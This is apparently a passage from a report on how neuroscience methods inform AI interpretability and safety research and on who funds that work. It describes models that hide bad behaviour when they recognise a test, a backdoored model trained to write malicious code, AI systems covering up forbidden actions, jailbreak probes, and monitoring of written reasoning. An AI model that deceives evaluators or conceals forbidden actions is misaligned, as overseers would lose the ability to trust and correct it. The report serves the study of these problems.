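Similarities between AI interpretability methods and neuroscience methods don't always mean that one field influenced the other. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by which inputs they treat as alike, did come from neuroscience, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The review also describes probes as essentially equivalent to an established way of analysing brain scans. But both probes and that method apply ordinary statistical classifiers, which AI researchers could have taken up without reading any neuroscience.

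| In neuroscience | In AI models | Likely origin of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Responses of single units to artificial inputs | Borrowed from vision research |
| Lesions | Ablation | Borrowed, including the name |
| Decoding | Probes | Probably reinvented from ordinary statistics |
| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders | Borrowed, by way of machine learning |
| Representational similarity analysis | The same method | Borrowed directly |
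| Stimulation of chosen neurons | Replacing or steering activations | Developed mostly within AI |

### The microprocessor test

A method borrowed from neuroscience may work as intended and still not explain much. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and Atari's games console, and treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours. They had the full wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors without noise.

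They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games but not the others. No transistor is dedicated to a particular game, although a naive neuroscientist might report a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Each helps carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that one game needs at start-up and another doesn't. Some transistors also had neat tuning curves for pixel brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.

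Benster explains in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that an electrical engineer would want a description that divides the chip into working parts. The neuroscience methods found real patterns but did not lead to such a description. This is awkward for AI researchers because Jonas and Kording had nearly all the advantages that make artificial networks seem easier to study than brains, including complete access, but still couldn't tell which measurements mattered.

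The test is weaker evidence against careful use of the methods. Jonas and Kording drew their conclusion about methods "used naïvely", and three games are a very small sample of what a chip can do. An experimenter who compared hundreds of short programs might have noticed that the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistors helped perform addition. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, as researchers later did with sparse autoencoders.

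### Sparse autoencoders under test

Olshausen and Field could check their patterns against decades of recordings from V1, but nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, identifying users who ask a chatbot for something harmful.

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, using 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to get around the model's safety training, and the test set used jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen. An ordinary linear probe, which used all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar set. A probe limited to a few autoencoder features did worse on that set, although the researchers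 had expected it to do better because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. With five or more features, it was almost perfect on familiar kinds of request but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The team found one use for the features, which exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. It still gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing several other disappointing results as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of these in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and also found that simple methods could match the apparent successes of autoencoders. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they found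 a strong enough method for comparison. The two studies share some authors, so they aren't fully independent.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's choice of task. If researchers already have labelled examples of harmful requests, an ordinary classifier is suitable, and even a perfect autoencoder might not beat it. He expects interpretability to be most useful when no dataset can separate two mechanisms. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as correct or the one it predicts the user will believe, and these are usually the same. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are less effective for acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. This defence is fair, but a discovery tool still has to find concepts that the model uses.

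*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, tested that on artificial data whose true features were known in advance, much as Jonas and Kording had recommended. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. One possible cause is the sparsity penalty. If two features at right angles often occur together, each at strength 1, an autoencoder that learns both has a penalty of 2λ. One that learns a single combined feature rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of √2λ, about 1.41λ, so training can favour the combined feature over the two true ones.

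Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, questions whether autoencoders were needed. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. After he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were interpretable. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mineault and colleagues had cited estimates between 0% and 35% for units with a single meaning.

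Some of that gap comes from definitions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew, but a stricter reader might count several. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on such choices. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters welcomes the work in a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to leading companies' closed models. Labels that fit the prompts researchers tried could also fail in unfamiliar situations, where safety matters most.

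If Cammarata is right, the comparison with neuroscience was partly misleading. During the 2010s, neuroscientists shifted from studying single neurons to studying the joint activity of populations, and interpretability researchers soon made a similar shift. Mixed responses are common in the brain, but that was never strong evidence that artificial networks had to work the same way.

### A theory of consciousness as a guide to Claude

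In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published the most ambitious recent application of neuroscience to AI models, which draws on *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it and the person can report it.

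In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something in Claude that functions like a global workspace, using five properties from research on conscious access. The model should be able to report the information in the workspace, call it up on request, reason with it and apply it to different tasks, and only a small part of the model's activity should be available in these ways.

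To find such information, they measured how a small change in activity at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged the effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

**J** = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**(layer)

Multiplying an activation by **J** and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it outputs them. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model with this part of its activity suppressed could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

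The method also has direct uses in safety. During behavioural tests, Claude's lists sometimes included "fake" or "fictional", and when the team removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had previously concealed. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. The method works only for concepts that fit in a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

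Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's full architecture in Claude. The theory describes the human brain as having separate processors and signals that circulate between areas. Claude has no obviously separate processors, and information in its workspace spreads in a single pass from earlier to later layers.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists known for developing global workspace theory, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" because it makes the theory mechanistic and testable. They discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while it was under way, and the team changed its report partly in response, so their commentary isn't an independent review. Their praise also concerns the result's value to neuroscience. For AI safety, the theory mainly helped the team decide what to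 look for. The measuring technique was a refinement of the "logit lens", an existing interpretability tool.

### Safety work that pays off sooner

Interpretability is still a small field. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers are trying to reverse-engineer networks, and two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, the DeepMind team said it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to focus on specific safety problems. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and developing new methods only when these fail.

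A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this proved difficult. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

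Methods that translate activations into ordinary text have become more important. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method to find cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. The method keeps the autoencoder but replaces sparsity, the part that came from the study of V1, with language. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require the description to be true, so the auditors checked their findings by other means. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that produce text, but they aren't reliable enough to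 be the main defence.

Some researchers still work on the older methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work on neurons.

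### What the roadmap would add

Mineault and colleagues conceded in 2024 that AI researchers might already have absorbed many of the useful insights from neuroscience. Later results mostly support this view. The DeepMind team found ordinary probes hard to outperform, and Anthropic's text-based tools depend on language models rather than methods neuroscientists invented. However, the 2024 roadmap proposes several ideas that were uncommon in interpretability.

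Dynamical systems analysis treats a network as a state that changes over time according to a rule, **x**(*t* + 1) = *F*(**x**(*t*)). Researchers look for states where the network stays put (*F*(**x**) = **x**) and check whether it returns to them after a small push. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak studied a network trained to remember the positions of three on-off switches. They found eight stable states, one for each combination of positions, which explained how the network's memory worked. The method suits recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Standard transformers pass each word through a fixed series of layers and have no equally natural state to follow. Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest applying the method to newer recurrent designs, but it will matter for safety only if developers use those designs in powerful systems.

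They also want to adapt methods from connectomics, which explain a circuit through its wiring as well as its activity. AI researchers already have the wiring, since they have every weight. For example, Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Anyone who studies fly brains would naturally ask whether connections predict effects, but AI researchers could also have reached this question on their own, since they had been tracing circuits through weights for years.

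Another proposal is to build models that are easier to understand from the start, with separate modules, sparse connections or units arranged in space, as neurons are. Cammarata's InceptionV1 results suggest that architecture can greatly affect legibility. But engineers made those architectural changes to help deep networks learn, and the gain in legibility was accidental. A company would have less reason to adopt a modular design that made its models perform worse.

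Mineault and colleagues also call for clearer definitions of "interpretable", for instance by measuring how short a description of a network can be. The dispute over how many functions a neuron has shows why a definition would help. Neuroscientists' experience may be more useful here than new tools, because they have already made many of the mistakes that interpretability researchers risk repeating and have worked out controls for some of them. That experience could stop a safety team from trusting a misleading ablation or probe, and using it doesn't require new brain recordings.

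The roadmap describes the opposite direction, from AI to neuroscience, as underexplored. An artificial network is close to an ideal brain for experiments, and researchers can use it to find out which methods work before trying them on animals. Digital twins of the visual cortex would be a good place to start, since researchers can edit every unit in a twin and use an inception loop to check the results in the animal. Any benefit to AI safety would be indirect and would depend on finding something in the animal's brain that engineers could use.

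## Who funds and runs the work

Interpretability research mostly requires computers and staff, but many of the roadmap's other proposals also require animals, microscopes or brain scanners. Governments pay for much of this neuroscience, usually for medical or scientific reasons. Among private donors who connect brain research with AI safety, the two with the largest known commitments made their fortunes in cryptocurrency.

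### The Amaranth Foundation and Enigma

James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, founded the Amaranth Foundation, which led the 2024 roadmap. Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024) puts his total commitment to brain and longevity research at $200 million. The Amaranth Foundation's *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience* gives a smaller and probably older figure of over $50 million donated and committed. That money covers NeuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of people who live past 100, and new devices for recording or stimulating the brain. Neither source gives a separate figure for AI safety.

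The foundation's stated mission is to support ambitious ideas in longevity and neuroscience. Its connection to AI safety is through staff member Patrick Mineault, whose job it describes as creating "a path toward safe AI by learning from the brain".

In 2024 Bloomberg's Ashlee Vance reported that Amaranth had put $30 million into the Enigma Project, the Stanford group that builds large models of the visual cortex. Enigma's partner is IMEC, a Belgian microchip research centre, and its leaders are Andreas Tolias, Tirin Moore, Sophia Sanborn and Barun Dutta, according to a Granted AI listing. In Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), Mineault credits a new generation of Neuropixels electrode probes with a fourfold increase in throughput and calls Enigma's collection of recordings the largest of its kind. He works for Amaranth, so this isn't an outside assessment.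 Stanford contributes computing time, and the team's training runs have grown from 8 to 64 advanced graphics processors.

People describe Enigma's purpose differently for different audiences. The 2024 summary of Fickel's giving lists "digital brain modeling for safer AI" among his projects. Stanford emphasises basic neuroscience, neurological disorders, brain-computer interfaces and AI that learns more like a brain, and does not mention safety. According to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias*, Tolias wants to design AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable". Interpretability would help with assurance, while greater intelligence and efficiency would make AI more capable.

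### Convergent Research and its brain projects

Fickel also supports E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, two of the focused research organizations that Convergent Research has launched. Convergent is a non-profit that Adam Marblestone co-founded and runs. According to Neurotech Futures, it began in 2021 and has put $400 million into about a dozen such organizations, which typically start with $50 million to $100 million each for five to seven years. The total averages only about $33 million each, less than the typical starting amount, so some of the organizations may be smaller than usual or may not have received all their money yet.

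Most of Convergent Research's money goes to work unrelated to the brain. Its *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* includes projects on proteins, unintended drug effects, ocean carbon storage and computer-checked mathematics. E11 Bio's other backers are Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation.

The portfolio lists E11 Bio's purpose as accelerating neuroscience and improving human health. Convergent Research's separate profile, *E11 Bio*, mentions AI safety only in the last of four targets. The first three are cheaper brain maps, maps with more molecular detail, and new therapies and brain-computer interfaces. A donor could reasonably support all of this out of concern about brain disorders, without considering AI.

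Forest Neurotech, founded in 2023, develops ultrasound implants for imaging the whole brain, a technology the Amaranth roadmap recommends. Its backers are Fickel, the Schmidts, the Bechtel foundation and Griffin Catalyst. In 2026 its team helped found the company Merge Labs, which launched with $252 million. Convergent regards this as proof that its model can attract large private investment. For donors concerned with safety, it also means a company with other priorities may develop the tools.

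### Astera supports both a warning and an attempt

The Astera Institute funds Steven Byrnes, whose work is the clearest example of neuroscience research done for AI safety. Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, started Astera in 2020 with his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes thanks McCaleb and Astera for supporting him since August 2022, but he does not give the amount. Astera lists him as a fellow. It typically supports its fellows for several years and lets them run their own projects.

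Byrnes spent 2025 applying his theory of the brain to the design of safe AI. One of his two plans is to give a system suitable desires and hope they last as it keeps learning, and the other is to build its reward function from human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems, and he isn't sure anyone can solve them. His main worry about the second is that social instincts may produce good behaviour only in a mind that runs at human speed and lives among people who can restrain it.

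He also doubts that companies will ever have an immediate commercial reason to do the most important alignment research. If he is right, work like his will depend on donors or governments.

Astera's newer programmes are much larger. Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for explaining how the brain recognises faces and objects. She hypothesises that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic elements and rules for combining them, much as a language uses words and grammar. Her team will first record neurons across many stimuli and behaviours to look for these elements. It will then stimulate neurons in patterns the theory predicts, to see whether this creates or changes a particular perception.

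In February 2026 Astera hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its work on brain-inspired AGI. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade and gave its goal as "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". Forbes' *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026) treats this as additional to the $600 million, which would bring the total to $1.6 billion, about 41% of McCaleb's estimated $3.9 billion fortune. Neurotech Futures, however, gives a single figure of more than $1 billion for Astera's research, fellowships and investments together.

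McCaleb argues that brain-like AI would be safer because current systems are alien to us, and with a system that works more like a brain there is "a better chance we can understand it". Astera also hopes that brain-like systems will be naturally aligned with human cognition. But a machine could see the same objects and use the same concepts as a person and still pursue a harmful goal. Neuroscientists also can't yet fully explain a brain, so a brain-like machine might be no easier to understand.

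Safety is less prominent in *Understanding and engineering consciousness*, Astera's later account of Tsao's programme. The main aims there are to explain conscious experience, write experiences into the brain and treat brain disorders. One listed topic, how the self acquires motivations, is close to Byrnes's interests.

Astera therefore supports both Byrnes and the kind of project he worries about. He expects brain-like AI to have dangerous motives by default, and he writes for future developers who won't know what to put in its "reward function". George's team could be among those developers, since its research includes how a system should attribute rewards to earlier actions. Having both in one organisation could help if the team uses what Byrnes learns.

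The two efforts differ greatly in size. George hopes to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. Astera plans to publish its findings openly, so if George's team succeeded before anyone had a good reward function, other developers could use the method without one.

### Small grants from the Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute, which ran the workshops on brain emulation, gives money explicitly to reduce the risks from advanced AI. It awards $5 million a year across 39 areas, according to its *New $5M RFPs, tickets for Vision Weekend, grants deadline*. That is an average of about $128,000 per area. The areas include brain-computer interfaces, brain-aligned AI models and "lo-fi" brain emulations, which are cheaper and less detailed than full ones.

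Foresight Institute's latest call for proposals closed on 31 October 2026, and the review should take about three months. According to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and recipients can also get computing power and a desk in San Francisco or Berlin. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work there in person. Brain emulation projects are eligible. The judging criteria include how much a project would reduce existential risk from AI and whether it can produce concrete results within one to three years.

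Those terms suit a small software project, such as a better program for tracing neurons, but not a brain map or a large recording programme. Max Schons estimates that a well-tested emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva would cost $100 million, which equals Foresight's entire grant budget for 20 years.

### New private money in 2026

Several new ventures want to learn from the brain on a larger scale. In June 2026 the AI start-up Flourish reportedly raised $500 million from investors including Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026). Another company, Metamorphic, trains large models on neural recordings, and its founders previously worked on Enigma, MICrONS and Neuropixels. The company says in a job advert, *General Application*, that it is looking for the principles that make brains efficient, flexible and robust. Robustness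 is one of the roadmap's safety goals, but the advert presents it as part of building better AI.

In November Stanford announced the Digital Brain Project, which will scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years. Venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for it, with additional money from Clara Wu Tsai, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Stanford won't disclose the amount. The recordings would cost $8.4 million at the illustrative scanner price of $600 an hour used earlier, before salaries and computing.

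Each volunteer would provide about 140 hours of data, well above the minimum of tens of hours that Mineault and colleagues recommend for fine-tuning AI on brain activity. The dataset could therefore be useful for safety research, whatever its donors intended. The Transmitter reports doubts about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility.

### Public money for other purposes

Governments paid for much of the evidence behind the digital twin proposal. Bai lists the funders of the main mouse study as IARPA (the research agency of the US intelligence services), the National Science Foundation, three of the US National Institutes of Health, the European Research Council and Germany's DFG. IARPA and the NIH's BRAIN Initiative also sponsored MICrONS, the mouse wiring map, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The project's full name,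 Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, reflects IARPA's interest in better algorithms.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports new ways to treat and communicate with the brain. In 2025 it gave Forest Neurotech a grant for clinical testing in the UK. Neurotech Futures also describes three ARIA projects on implants that combine living cells with electronics. These projects could eventually improve human brain recordings, but they are medical.

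The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave it extra money for ten budget years, the last of which ended in September 2026. Any further money has to come from annual budgets or a new law.

Data sharing is also at risk. The Transmitter warned that Neurodata Without Borders, a widely used system for sharing neural recordings, might go unmaintained after its main grant ended in March 2026. Neuroscientists have objected to a proposed NIH policy that would restrict access to human brain scans and genetic data. Safety researchers who want to train models on existing recordings need both the data and the software to read them.

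The Institute for Progress (IFP) advocates for public funding of this field. It published Marblestone and Andrew Payne's proposal for a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, which would map five mammal brains. They want Congress to pay for it through the National Science Foundation because the Cures Act gave multi-year funding only to the NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative. IFP could not cover the initiative's $30 million a year itself, since its budget is roughly $10 million a year, according to a comparison in Neurotech Futures.

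A recent White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, gives the proposal some indirect support. It recommends focused research organizations and cites mapping the wiring of the mammalian brain as an example of work that needs a long-lasting engineering team. This strengthens the case for how to organise such a project, but the report doesn't allocate money for one.

### The sums compared

The table leaves out projects with undisclosed funding, including Byrnes's research. Adding the rows together would probably count some money twice.

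| Source of money | What it supports | Sum and date | Stated purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Small grants in 39 areas, some of them neurotechnology | $5 million a year | AI safety | Committed |
| US Congress | Maps of five mammal brains | $150 million over five years (2025) | AI safety, medicine and computing | Requested |
| Astera | George's brain-inspired AGI | Over $1 billion over ten years (2026) | Building AI, with safety as one aim | Committed |
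| Astera | Tsao's neuroscience programme | Over $600 million over ten years (2025) | Neuroscience, with possible benefits for AI | Committed |
| James Fickel | Brain and longevity research | $200 million (2024) | Neuroscience and health | Committed |
| Amaranth Foundation | Enigma | $30 million (2024) | Neuroscience, sometimes presented as AI safety | Committed |
| Convergent Research | About a dozen organisations, two of them for brain research | $400 million (2021 to 2026) | Mostly other sciences | Invested |
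| BRAIN Initiative | BRAIN CONNECTS | $150 million (from 2023) | Neuroscience | Committed |

In the table, only Foresight has committed money mainly for AI safety, and most of its 39 areas have nothing to do with the brain. Over ten years, Foresight's programme would come to $50 million, about 3% of Astera's two commitments combined.

### Authors who would carry out the work

At least six of the Amaranth roadmap's fourteen original authors hold positions at organisations that fund the work or could carry it out:

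- Mineault and Joanne Peng work for Amaranth. Peng, the research director, leads its investments in Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech.
- Tolias and Sanborn help to lead Enigma.
- Marblestone runs Convergent Research and sits on Amaranth's advisory board. He has also been a consultant to Astera.
- Payne runs E11 Bio.

Marblestone and Payne disclose their roles in the text of their proposal to Congress. Amaranth has a sister organisation, Starbloom Capital, which invests in NeuroAI companies.

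Such overlaps are common in small technical fields, where the people who know what a tool can do are often the ones building it. The roadmap, the congressional proposal and E11 Bio's plans all favour cheaper brain maps, but they share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent recommendations would be.

### The main AI safety funders

The largest sources of money for AI safety research outside companies include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. None of them is listed as a backer of E11 Bio or Forest Neurotech, credited with funding the mouse digital twin, or thanked by Byrnes for support in 2025. They may have funded related work elsewhere. AI safety funders and neuroscience researchers do have some contact, since Marblestone has advised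 Open Philanthropy.

The way these funders choose projects may favour smaller ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in 2026 also from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a method in which the funder and a group of advisers estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the size of each grant follows from those estimates. This works well for a group that could hire one more researcher, but less well for a brain map, which may be of little use until it is nearly complete.

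In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $203,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network, which studies the theory of how agents reason and pursue goals. A $30 million mouse connectome would cost nearly 150 times as much.

EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has also launched a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, mainly in technical safety and governance. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to do very well. Theoretical work on reward functions could fit that approach because it requires paying a researcher but not equipping a laboratory.

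## How safety researchers outside neuroscience have responded

Brain research gets little of the money given specifically for AI safety, and it seems to get little attention from safety researchers. Most of the documented debate is about Steven Byrnes's theory, or neuroscience in general, rather than the Amaranth roadmap.

### Reactions to the roadmap

Jan Leike is probably the best-known safety researcher with a documented connection to the roadmap, whose authors thanked him for feedback. The acknowledgement isn't evidence that he endorses the proposals, because authors often thank people who disagreed with them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists him with Anthropic's scalable alignment team.

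The forum summary of the roadmap invited researchers, engineers, policymakers and funders to get in touch, but it appears to have drawn no public comments. Outside neuroscience and AI, RealKM (2026), a knowledge management magazine, summarised the roadmap's eight proposals and the safety problem each one addresses. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the roadmap as a reference. The summary and the reference are not assessments of whether the proposals would work.

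### Surveys of technical safety research

The annual surveys give a better idea of how much attention the subject gets. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* at first left out Byrnes, who had been in the previous edition. He pointed this out in a comment, and the reviewers added an entry. They estimated that one person worked on his line of research full-time, named Astera as the funder, and wrote "Not found" under critiques. A year later, Arb Research raised the estimate to between one and five people and linked to one critic, who writes as Tsvi BT.

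Other small research programmes have attracted much more argument. The 2024 review listed eight critics of "shard theory", which treats human motivation as a model for how an AI system's motives might form, and estimated that one to ten people worked on it. So the near absence of listed criticism of Byrnes probably reflects a lack of attention more than general agreement, and his programme's small size doesn't fully explain it.

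The table gives some of the 2025 estimates from the survey's website, Shallow Review.

| Research programme | What researchers do | Full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Work out how human social instincts arise and what AI could copy | 1–5 | 6 |
| Human inductive biases | Look for links between how people and AI systems learn | 4 | 6 |
| Scientist AI | Build systems that explain the world but don't pursue goals | 1–10 | 2 |
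| Control | Get useful work from AI that may be trying to evade safety measures | 5–50 | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's activity into interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |

The first two programmes have five to nine people between them. According to Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, people learn trust, honesty and a willingness to accept correction, so understanding how might help future AI systems learn them too. The outputs listed there include Muttenthaler's study of which pictures people find similar, which didn't require a brain scanner.

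At least five times as many people work on sparse coding as on those two programmes combined, and sparse coding comes from a theory of the visual cortex. The survey groups research by its use in AI safety rather than its origin, so it counts sparse coding as interpretability. The staff figures for brain-related programmes therefore understate the influence of neuroscience, although few people who train sparse autoencoders would describe their work as brain research.

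Neuroscience laboratories pose the opposite problem. The 2024 review estimated that Andrew Saxe's laboratory, which studies learning in brains and artificial networks, had 10 to 50 people, but only part of its work concerned safety. The reviewers expected any safety benefit to come from others using its results. A project like Enigma would pose the same problem, since most of its staff study vision.

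All these numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the subjects. They went through every Alignment Forum post and every alignment preprint they could identify, but they say they mostly capture work that already has a clear research question. None of their technical research categories is specifically for connectomes, sensory digital twins or whole brain emulation.

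### International priorities

Yoshua Bengio co-signed the 2022 paper that called for NeuroAI. He is also the first-named author of two international documents on AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a long list of contributors that includes none of the Amaranth roadmap's authors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its executive summary doesn't mention neuroscience.

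The omission reflects the sources and priorities of the two editions rather than a rejection. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on existing research plans, including those of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, so its contributors were less likely to see a proposal from outside those plans. The 2026 edition also concentrates on urgent problems such as cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, freely downloadable models, and systems that behave differently during tests. Its contributors believe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Anyone who agrees has a reason to make companies use those methods before funding a long programme of brain research.

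Britain's Alignment Project is more open to unusual ideas. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it deliberately chose areas that safety researchers "currently underrate". AISI says the project's funding has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million. The fund usually gives up to £1 million per project.

The Alignment Project funds research on the human mind, mainly the minds of people who supervise AI. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes studying how raters' biases distort a model's training, whether a debate between two models helps a less expert judge, and how auditors can stay alert when almost everything they check is harmless. None of its suggested projects uses brain recordings.

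One of its questions is whether developers should give more weight to ratings from confident or well-calibrated people. Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, and a given rater is right with probability *p*. The best weight for that rater's vote is then ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the more reliable rater outweighs five of the less reliable ones combined. Asking people how sure they are costs much less than scanning them for signs of doubt, although it can't detect doubts they choose to hide.

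Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University, co-authored the Amaranth roadmap and is one of the Alignment Project's seven listed expert advisers. In his statement for the project, he argues that cognitive science can guide the development of aligned AI and help people anticipate how AI will change human thinking.

### Supporters from other fields

Most supporters from outside neuroscience, including Byrnes, want to use its ideas, and few are asking for new recordings. Arb Research describes Byrnes's plan as a fairly direct route to alignment, in which developers would make training reflect the rewards that shape people. Arb also places the work among efforts aimed at the worst case, which the 2024 review describes as a world where AI systems commonly seek power and hide their intentions. Much of the industry assumes, more hopefully, that it can correct models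 as problems appear. Even a speculative theory of where decent motives come from is attractive to someone who expects the worst case.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, interviewed Byrnes on its podcast in April 2025. The episode, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), covered why he thinks brain-inspired methods may be the most plausible route to AGI, and compared an AGI that people control with one that has social instincts of its own. The interview shows interest in his argument but isn't an endorsement of his research plan.

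AE Studio, a software consultancy, made a larger commitment. It originally put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping that enhancing people's mental abilities would help them solve problems such as alignment. It later shifted to working directly on AI systems, where it still expects its neuroscience background to help. Both annual reviews list Cameron Berg, who wrote the 2021 essay on neuroscience and alignment theory, among the company's researchers.

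### Whether the research can arrive in time

AE Studio attributed the change to "shortening timelines." Its version of the speed objection is unusually informative because the company already believed in brain-computer interfaces and had spent its own money on them.

The roadmap accepts much of the objection, calling it a "justified criticism" that neuroscience has been too slow to affect AI. Its case depends on making neuroscience much faster. Company leaders' forecasts for fully automating AI research and development range from mid-2027 to 2035 in a table compiled by Arb Research. These leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, but they also control much of the spending that could produce it.

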